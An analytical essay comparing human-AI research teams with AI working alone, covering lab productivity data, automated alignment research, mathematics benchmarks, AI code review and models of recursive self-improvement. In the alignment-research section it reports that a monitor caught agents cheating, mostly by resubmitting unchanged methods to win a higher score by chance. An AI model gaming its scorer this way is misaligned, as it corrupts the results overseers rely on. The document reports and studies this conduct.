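Most experiments also measure average accuracy, which can miss the value of preventing a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person who lowers the average slightly but catches a few very serious errors. The go results show that a system far better than any human on average can still make such errors. They also show that the errors can be hard to find, since a program built for the purpose exposed one that people had missed in years of play.

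## Research teams and AI working alone: the evidence so far

Evidence about research is much less direct than the freestyle chess results. A full comparison needs scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, but most studies compare only two of these. Studies without a score for the AI alone measure only augmentation, which is how much the AI improves the human's performance, and those without a team score show only which partner is stronger. Studies without a score for the human alone exaggerate the team's advantage whenever the human is the stronger partner. For example, if a human scores 60, an AI 40 and the team 62, the team is 22 points better than the AI but only 2 points better than the human.

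### Figures from inside the laboratories

AI companies have more data than anyone else about researchers working with AI, but nearly all of it describes human-AI teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This compares today's teams with the company's engineers in earlier years, some of whom already had AI help. Code is also only one part of research, and the figure doesn't show what Anthropic's Claude models would have produced without human direction. Anthropic also describes Claude as equal to or better than skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but much weaker at choosing goals. This compares AI with humans, so it suggests where a person might help but doesn't show that adding one improves the results.

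A controlled trial could remove some of these problems by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. It would still measure only augmentation. If developers took five hours over a task without AI and three with it, an agent working alone might have needed one hour, or might never have finished.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is even less reliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

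OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. Such a system is part of a team rather than an autonomous AI researcher, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though this figure measures effort rather than results.

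Over about six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is the figure most relevant to whether human-AI teams have an advantage over AI alone. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. The sample also depends on which tasks researchers chose to give to agents.

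This is good evidence that the agents, as researchers use them, depend on people, but it doesn't show how much better the teams do than the agents would alone. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks and 70 succeed, 40 of them after an intervention. The agents alone would have completed 30 if every intervention rescued a task that would otherwise have failed, or 70 if they would have recovered by themselves every time. If some of the 30 failures happened because a researcher sent the agent in the wrong direction, the agents might have done better alone. To find out, OpenAI would have to withhold help from a random sample of struggling agents and see how many recovered.

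The human-alone score is missing too, and success rate may be the wrong measure. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would take, so a skilled person could presumably complete most of them. By success rate alone, the human might beat both the agents and the team. But the team saves time. In the invented example, 100 six-hour tasks would take a researcher 600 hours. If each of the 40 interventions takes half an hour and the researcher does the 30 failed tasks by hand, the total is 200 hours, plus the time needed to write instructions and check results. That could be a large and valuable gain even if the team never completed a task that the researcher couldn't.

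OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may just prefer to do the planning themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure how far AI research has been automated, partly because almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

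### Research with a score to improve

A study of alignment research comes closest to a three-way comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

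For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way of training a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

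closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model's score fails to improve on any benchmark. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified whatever its score.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but not to think of it. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

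Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of AI with humans is uneven. The agents saw their scores and tried again, but the researchers had a single attempt. The scoring rule makes the researchers' disadvantage worse, because an idea that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. An agent can improve its result on the third benchmark on its next attempt, but the human researcher never learns of the problem. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the test of general abilities.

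The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with an average of roughly four human ideas per fault. If every method were equally good and scores differed only through measurement noise, the best of 150 would typically score about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. The agents' lead is therefore evidence that many low-effort attempts with feedback beat a few high-effort ones without it, but not that the agents have better ideas.

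In a separate test, Chen and colleagues examined whether human ideas helped the agents. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to implement the human idea faithfully and then try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

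Starting from a human idea gave teams no visible advantage in this kind of work. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but the test does not support so broad a claim. The human in these teams contributed one idea before any results existed and then left, so nobody looked at the scores after ten hours and suggested a different approach. In chess, this would be closer to choosing the opening for an unattended engine than to playing as a centaur. The agents in both groups had also read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by humans, so the test measured only whether one more human idea helped.

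The result is worse for the human once cost is counted. Running an agent's language model cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the processors that trained the small models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. A sponsor who had already paid for one run would apparently do better to pay for a second run than to pay a researcher for a starting idea for the first.

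Before the agents began, however, people had chosen the faults, validated the benchmarks, set the rules and built the system that enforced them. The rules mattered, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. But the monitor was another AI, so no person had to watch each run to catch these cases.

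In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early, partly trained version of the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 and had it reduce all ten faults at once. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. If, as seems likely, Anthropic's staff did that training with plenty of AI help, the seven-point gap compares AI alone with a human-AI team. The comparison is very rough because Sonnet 5 aimed directly at the audit score and could change only the training data, while Anthropic's staff had far more time and data and had to make the model behave well in many ways that the audit did not cover.

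### Research without a score

Most research has no numerical score to improve. A researcher must decide what would count as an answer, and sometimes that the whole approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make these judgments. The team gave an agent the central question from each of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would.

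One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

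Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1. The reviewers had their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

The agents had some human help, though none of it specific to the research. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. The extra time and the rewrite could only have improved the papers, so the scores, if anything, slightly overstate how well AI does working alone.

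These scores have no proper human counterpart, because nobody in the experiment graded the original papers on the same scale. The researchers who wrote those papers had also worked for months, with far more computing power. They may well have used AI too, as most machine learning researchers did by 2026. The study therefore compares an agent with either people without AI or human-AI teams, and we don't know which. It does support the conclusion that a group including people was still well ahead of an agent alone on two questions of this kind.

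It also shows that a person might have helped when the agents' first ideas didn't work at once. The ideas themselves were reasonable, and the original authors recognised them as similar to their own early approaches, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a human starting idea adds little. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, then spent most of its remaining 110 hours defending a negative conclusion.

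The AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked and artificial data. But they listed these serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats. A researcher who read the drafts on the second day might have told the agent to get better data or start again. This would have taken little work, much like a freestyle player directing an engine to the one line that needed a deeper search. But the agents might not have used this advice well, since Kirgis and colleagues had told them in advance to spend longer exploring, and they didn't.

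The agents did better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the software bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. A person probably no longer adds anything to this part of the work by fixing code.

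Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software. Sol used better data but also failed to make an original contribution, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team has not yet tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has since done much better than Sol in mathematics.

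Blind peer review is another way to compare AI with people, because reviewers grade AI papers alongside papers by people who may or may not have used AI. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give reasons not to read much into such results. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

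### Mathematics

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so work by AI guided by people and by AI working alone can be judged by the same standard. Researchers have studied both, but on different problems.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents work on a problem while a mathematician reads their drafts and redirects them. Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, gave it an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved questions in group theory. The system produced a proof, but one of its reviewing agents found a gap. Lackenby read the failed proof, thought the strategy very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof. Lackenby generalised the result and added examples, and a final AI review found two minor errors, which he corrected.

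This is the clearest example of a team edge in research, because there is some evidence of how people, the AI and the team each did on the same problem. People had not solved it, the AI's own attempt had failed, and the two together succeeded. But nobody knows whether the system would have filled the gap if it had run for another day, or whether Lackenby would have found a proof working alone.

In two other cases, the mathematician's contribution came mostly before the AI's. Gergely Bérczi wrote a note giving the background to several conjectures and suggesting a possible direction, based partly on his experiments with another AI system. The agents then produced proofs of two of the conjectures, which people were still checking in detail when Zheng and colleagues published. Semon Rezchikov supplied relevant papers and worked with the system to state his problem precisely, and the system then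 found a key lemma. This preparation may have been essential in either case, but nobody ran the system without it. Zheng and colleagues chose these cases as examples of success, and they mention that other users found the system less useful.

The same system has also worked unattended. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested it on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of problems with known answers. Zheng and colleagues switched off the features that let the system discuss a problem with a user or ask for help. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, a record in May 2026. The underlying model had scored 19 per cent in Epoch's usual set-up, with much less computing. The gain came from organising several agents and giving them more time. No mathematician worked with the system on the same 48 problems, so this result and Lackenby's success can't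 be used together to measure what human guidance adds.

Epoch's later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, an AI had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People chose the problems and built the system, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed the new formal statements. The models then worked without human guidance, with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each.

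A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. In extra attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000. These results show that AI can sometimes do publishable mathematics without help during the work, though 63 of the problems were still unsolved when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote.

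The selection guaranteed that people would score zero, because any problem that a mathematician had solved, alone or with AI, was no longer open and couldn't be on the list. That score therefore doesn't show that AI is now the stronger partner on such problems. Another project, First Proof, had the opposite bias. Its ten problems came from mathematicians who had already proved the results but not published them, so the human score was ten out of ten. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten. Neither set of problems can show whether people or AI are better at mathematics in general, and neither project tested a team.

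A team test on the Erdős problems could simply compare two unattended attempts with one attempt that a mathematician guides for two hours. The costs would match, because one attempt costs $300 and two hours of a researcher's time would cost the same at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Repeated attempts sometimes helped, since Astra solved two of its five problems in only one attempt out of three. But it also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the others, and another unattended attempt at those would probably have failed too. Human help could make a difference there, if anyone had a useful suggestion about a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

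More solutions followed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count of 17 is not comparable with the unattended score of two, because the page lists every solution, with or without AI, and most did not come from runs under the benchmark's rules.

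The amount of human help behind companies' results is often unknown. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results up to then had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about their experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who listed unclear human guidance among the weaknesses of this evidence, along with undisclosed costs and a habit of announcing successes but not failures. The guidance might have been extensive, or people might only have picked the problem. Commenting on an earlier set of OpenAI results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi suggests that often the only barrier was asking the right question, since other models could reach at least one of the same results once people knew what to try. If so, people still contribute by choosing the question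 well, but this may take them only a few minutes.

### Where a team edge is shown, plausible or absent

Human-AI teams have been shown to outperform AI alone only in isolated cases, of which Lackenby's is the best documented. His case fits the conditions under which human overrides help. A reviewing agent had already marked where the proof failed, so he didn't have to search hundreds of correct steps for one wrong one, and he risked little by proposing a repair that he and the system could then check. Mathematicians who know their field well may often help in this way, but a few successes selected from an unknown number of attempts can't show how often.

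Human-AI teams plausibly have an edge in open-ended machine learning research. People seem to be the stronger partner there, and in the older experiments teams did best when people were stronger, although the later analysis of generative AI did not clearly repeat the pattern. While people remain stronger, a trial that gave agents to some researchers and not others would be enough to measure the edge, without scoring the agents alone.

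The same is probably true of the multi-hour tasks at OpenAI, counting both the researchers' time and the number of successes. Researchers often intervene, and it would be surprising if most of their interventions were useless. But the agents are improving, and once they are better at these tasks than the researchers, frequent intervention will no longer be evidence that intervening helps. Freestyle chess players were still intervening in 2017, when centaurs scored no better than unattended engines.

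In research with a reliable score and cheap experiments, starting from a human's idea appears to give no advantage. Whether people could contribute later in such a project is untested, but their help would have to be worth its cost compared with running hundreds more attempts. In formal mathematics, it is unclear whether human help gives an advantage. AI working alone has solved problems that people had not, but nobody has reported how much better it does with a mathematician's help.

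In some research, nobody could currently measure a team's edge over AI working alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns parts of alignment research where the tasks are vague and the results are hard to check, so people and agents may miss the same systematic errors. A team could then look better than an agent alone because its report was more convincing, even if it was wrong just as often.

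## Where research differs from chess

Chess players see the whole position and choose from a short list of legal moves, but researchers can do neither. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) reposted an argument by the essayist Gwern that centaur chess lasted barely a decade. The post's title included the prediction that no useful partnership between people and machines would last longer than that. A reader replied that one can't generalise so easily from such games to everything people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and Cowen had made the same generalisation when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair complaint about Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection. Chess and research do differ, but some of the differences would make the centaur period in research shorter.

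### Choosing the goal

The rules of chess define winning, so freestyle teams never had to decide what they were trying to achieve. Researchers have to choose a question, decide what would count as an answer and judge whether the answer was worth having. Research has no final score from which an AI system could learn to do this, which should lengthen the centaur period.

Part of this work is guessing which questions will prove fruitful. This is a skill, and AI may become better at it than people, who can check the guesses later. The work also includes deciding which results people want. That is a matter of preference, and it is hard to see how an AI could be better than people at having their own preferences.

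Anthropic has tried to measure the skill. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

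The rise is about twice what luck would typically produce. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so the 64 per cent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers in general. The judge may also have favoured suggestions from a model like itself.

In another Anthropic project, people set the goal and AI agents did everything else. The project tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap was closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so they had not solved the problem people cared about despite a nearly perfect score, and somebody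 had to check the result to find that out.

Anthropic itself raises the possibility that research taste is just another capability that AI systems will eventually acquire. People's skill at choosing questions would then no longer be needed, but their preferences about what to study would still matter. However, a person can state a preference quickly, before the project starts, and leave the research to an autonomous AI. A sponsor who names a disease and waits for a treatment is a customer rather than a member of the team. Preferences keep people on the team only if they must keep restating them as results come in. This happens often in research, because an unexpected result can change what people want to know.

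### Slow and ambiguous feedback

A chess game ends in an undisputed result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. An experiment can take months, be expensive and fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect any near-term acceleration to be concentrated in tasks that are easy to verify, such as software, mathematics and games, with slow progress in messier fields. On that view, human-computer teams should keep their advantage longest in fields where feedback is slow and unreliable.

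Expensive experiments also make it worthwhile to pay someone to choose them well. Suppose half of all experiments on some question give a useful answer. If each experiment costs $10,000, a useful answer costs $20,000 on average. Paying a researcher $150 to think for an hour before each experiment is worthwhile if it raises the success rate above 50.75 per cent. If each experiment costs $100, a useful answer costs $200 on average, and the hour of thought is never worthwhile, because even a researcher who was always right would raise that cost to $250. This may be one reason why human starting ideas added nothing in Chen and colleagues' study, where experiments were cheap.

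Buying more computing power doesn't fully remove the constraint. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a related argument with a standard economic formula, in which researchers and computing can only partly replace each other. If the two have equal weight, n times as many researchers with the same computing speed up progress by a factor of

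S = (½ × n^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5)

Ten times as many researchers give a factor of 2.8, and a thousand times as many give about 10. An unlimited number gives 32, close to the roughly 30 that Forethought reports. The exponent of −0.2 is an assumption, and the limit depends heavily on it. But if something like this holds, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers gains little from adding more and a lot from choosing better experiments.

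Human researchers, like AIs, have to learn from slow and ambiguous results. One person sees the outcome of perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, whereas an AI could learn from the records of thousands of laboratories. Poor feedback also makes people worse partners. Freestyle chess players learned through long practice where their engines went wrong. Researchers who rarely find out whether their objections were right can't learn this about their AI, and overriding it helps only if they are right often enough. On balance, poor feedback probably lengthens the period in which human-AI teams outperform AI alone, because it slows the AI's improvement, but it also makes the team's advantage smaller and harder to detect.

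### No known best result

As chess engines approached perfect play, more and more games ended in draws that a human partner could not improve. Research has no known best result, and someone can usually generalise a proof or improve a treatment. People will therefore not become useless merely because an AI has done as well as possible and left nothing for them to add.

Still, room for improvement only helps a human partner who can find the improvement. AlphaZero's win over Stockfish showed that chess play could still improve in 2017, but centaurs were scoring no better than engines. Having no ceiling may even shorten the centaur period in research. In chess, a very strong player can draw against a perfect one, which limits how far behind anyone can fall. In research, the AI's lead over people could keep growing, and so could the progress lost in each hour it spends on its human partner's worse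 idea.

Some parts of research do have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 per cent efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. Bounded tasks with an automatic score are the most like chess, and AI has already passed people on some of them. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

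Research on AI also has a feedback loop that chess lacked, since Stockfish did not design the next version of Stockfish. AI systems now help to build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any more people or computing. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed one:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
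- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, where capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To meet the threshold, one more point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out to about 9 per cent a point when spread over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below 15 per cent, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

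If AI crossed the threshold, it might move quickly from clearly worse than human researchers to clearly better, leaving little time in which a human-AI team would outperform either alone. The acceleration might also be brief, because AI may speed up only some of the work, and progress would then stall on the rest.

### Many tasks at once

A chess team makes one move at a time, so a person can contribute only by changing that move. A research project has many tasks open at once, and a person can take one without overruling the AI. This lengthens the centaur period through what economists call comparative advantage, which means that a person can be worse than the AI at every task and still add to the total.

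Suppose an AI can do 10 analyses or make 2 project choices in an hour, while a human can do 1 analysis or make 1 choice. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 analyses for each choice it makes, while the human gives up only 1. The table shows what they can do in 10 hours if the work requires 10 project choices.

| Who does what | Project choices | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 50 |
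| AI makes the choices, human does analyses | 10 | 60 |
| Human makes the choices, AI does analyses | 10 | 100 |

The human is the slower partner but doubles the number of analyses by taking over the right job. Each choice the human makes saves the AI half an hour, enough for 5 analyses. But the AI has to explain the options and then read the decision, and if this takes it half an hour, nothing is gained. The time needed depends partly on how clearly the AI explains its work, an ability that helps a collaborator but that tests of AI alone don't measure.

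The example also assumes that the human chooses as well as the AI. If the human's choices led to analyses worth less than half as much as the AI's, 100 of them would be worth less than the 50 the AI could have done alone.

Cheaper AI removes the gain even if the human gets no worse. The human's choice saves half an hour of AI time, so it is worth what that half hour costs. If the AI costs $300 an hour, the choice saves $150, enough to pay a researcher for an hour at the rate in Chen and colleagues' study. At the roughly $4 an hour that they paid to run an agent's language model, it saves about $2. The human still has a comparative advantage in making choices, but a sponsor would do better to rent more AI.

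A faster AI has a similar effect. If it could do 1,000 analyses or make 200 choices an hour, each choice a human made would still free enough of the AI's time for 5 analyses. But that would be only 18 seconds, and almost any handover would take longer.

However, the price of AI time may not fall steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If laboratories want far more AI labour than their chips can supply, it could stay expensive, and people would remain worth employing for longer.

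People may also add variety. A chess win counts in full even if another team has won the same way, but discovering a result a second time is worth very little. Trammell notes that copies of one model share their biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals, provides some evidence. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, against 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI therefore hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but using only AI reviewers led to much more repetition.

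However, adding variety by giving five agents five different human ideas did not help them in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Trammell also expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to modify than a brain.

### Waiting for a person

When freestyle organisers allowed more time for human thought, an engine could not use it to start another game and score more points, whereas an AI doing research can run another experiment instead of waiting for a person.

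Suppose an AI needs 2 hours to plan an experiment, run it and study the result, and human review adds 6 hours. In 48 hours, the AI alone completes 24 cycles and the team completes 6, so each of the team's cycles must be worth four times as much as one of the AI's for the team to keep up. If the AI's cycle shrinks to 12 minutes and review still adds 6 hours, each reviewed cycle must be worth 31 times as much. A faster AI therefore shortens the centaur period, because a person's review has to add more value to make up for the delay.

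The team can reduce the loss by asking for a review less often. With one review after every ten cycles, it takes 26 hours to do what the AI alone does in 20, so the review has to improve the work by only 30 per cent to make up for the delay. The AI can also switch to other projects while it waits. With four projects in rotation it can stay busy, although each project still takes four times as long and the reviewer has to finish a review every two hours. The delay hardly matters when the experiment itself is slow, because six hours adds only 3 per cent to a 200-hour experiment.

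Cunningham and colleagues call the more general problem a bottleneck. Progress depends on several inputs, including human labour, data, and computing power to run experiments and the AI. If one is scarce and the others can't replace it, adding more of the others achieves less and less. Human labour could be the scarce input if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste.

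A research project might take 90 hours of execution and 10 hours of human direction. If AI makes the execution ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, and human direction accounts for about half of them. If AI makes the execution a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, 10 of which are human direction. As long as human direction takes 10 hours, the project can't become more than ten times faster.

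A person can be the bottleneck in a research team because the AI can't do their job or because nobody has let it try. Without that person, the team would fail in the first case but speed up in the second. The timesheets make the person look more and more important in either case.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company as this bottleneck developed. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

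The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The company mostly coped by reviewing less of the code by hand:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
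| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

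The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this is limited evidence about what the missing reviews had contributed. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and the gradual decay of a codebase. The company also chose which changes could skip human review, and it may have chosen the safer ones. To learn what the reviewers added, it would have to assign changes at random to human review or to AI review alone. The study compares developers with and without AI, so its main result is augmentation. Ciancarini and Pareschi stress that augmentation does not establish a team edge.

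The company's spending suggests that it was not yet in an AI period. By April 2026 it was paying about $856 a month per developer for Claude Code, its main AI tool, with no cap on use. That is far less than a developer's salary, so by the $1,000 test from *Cyborg Periods*, the company was still spending most of the money on people. Budgets may lag behind what the AI can do, but even a company that pushed AI this hard had not found it profitable to replace its developers.

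### Moving up to higher jobs

People often reply that humans will move to higher-level work. Once AI runs the experiments, humans will choose them, and when AI can do that too, humans will set the objectives and direct teams of agents. On this view, the centaur period continues because there is always some work left for people to do.

Chess players did move to higher-level work, from looking for tactics to preparing openings, steering the search and choosing between engines. This prolonged the centaurs' advantage, but by 2017 it was no longer measurable, and programs later took over even the choice between engines.

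People kept one higher-level job, writing the engines, for years after centaurs had lost their measurable edge. This is less reassuring for AI research, where the equivalent job is building better AI, which companies are trying to automate.

AI may also be taking over the job of judging research. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that AI will eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. The same pressure changed code review at He and colleagues' company. Anthropic also has Claude check proposed changes to its code, and estimates that checking every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

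AI reviewers are not yet good enough to replace people. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a panel of three AI reviewers found fault with 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the same specific criticisms. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82 per cent were correct. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried out AI reviews, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of survey respondents found them useful. However, 49 per cent thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of a paper. For now, reviewing seems to be in a centaur period, with AI in the lesser role.

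Chess offered only a few higher jobs, all within one game, whereas research might keep creating new ones. This is the best reason to think people could keep moving up for longer in research. However, a new job extends the centaur period only if people do it better than the AI or are cheap enough to be worth using. AI systems may be good at a new job from the start, particularly if it resembles one they already do.

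Directing more work also leaves less attention for each piece. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people moved from writing code to supervising it. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

### People kept for safety or accountability

A freestyle chess player who added nothing to the engine's play could let it choose every move, and nobody was worse off. A research laboratory may keep people involved even when they reduce its output, perhaps to catch a dangerous mistake, satisfy a regulator or take responsibility if something goes wrong.

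Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Their definitions allow research to be automatable without being automated, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. People could therefore remain in research, possibly for years, after human-AI teams stop outperforming AI alone.

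Safety complicates the comparison because it can count as part of the output. Suppose an AI alone produces research worth 100 units a year but has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does 2,000 units of damage. Human oversight cuts production to 90 units and the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent.

| | Research produced | Expected cost of accidents | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 20 | 80 |
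| AI with human oversight | 90 | 2 | 88 |

The team edge is −10 if we count only the research and +8 if we also count the accidents. A laboratory that sells the research and doesn't bear all the losses from an accident will act on the first figure, while the public has reason to care about the second. Competition would then push laboratories to remove people too early, and rules might be needed to keep people on the teams.

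Scientific American quotes Anthropic's view that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that alignment research can keep up. A pause would also give people more time to contribute as the AI's partners, but only because the AI had stopped improving.

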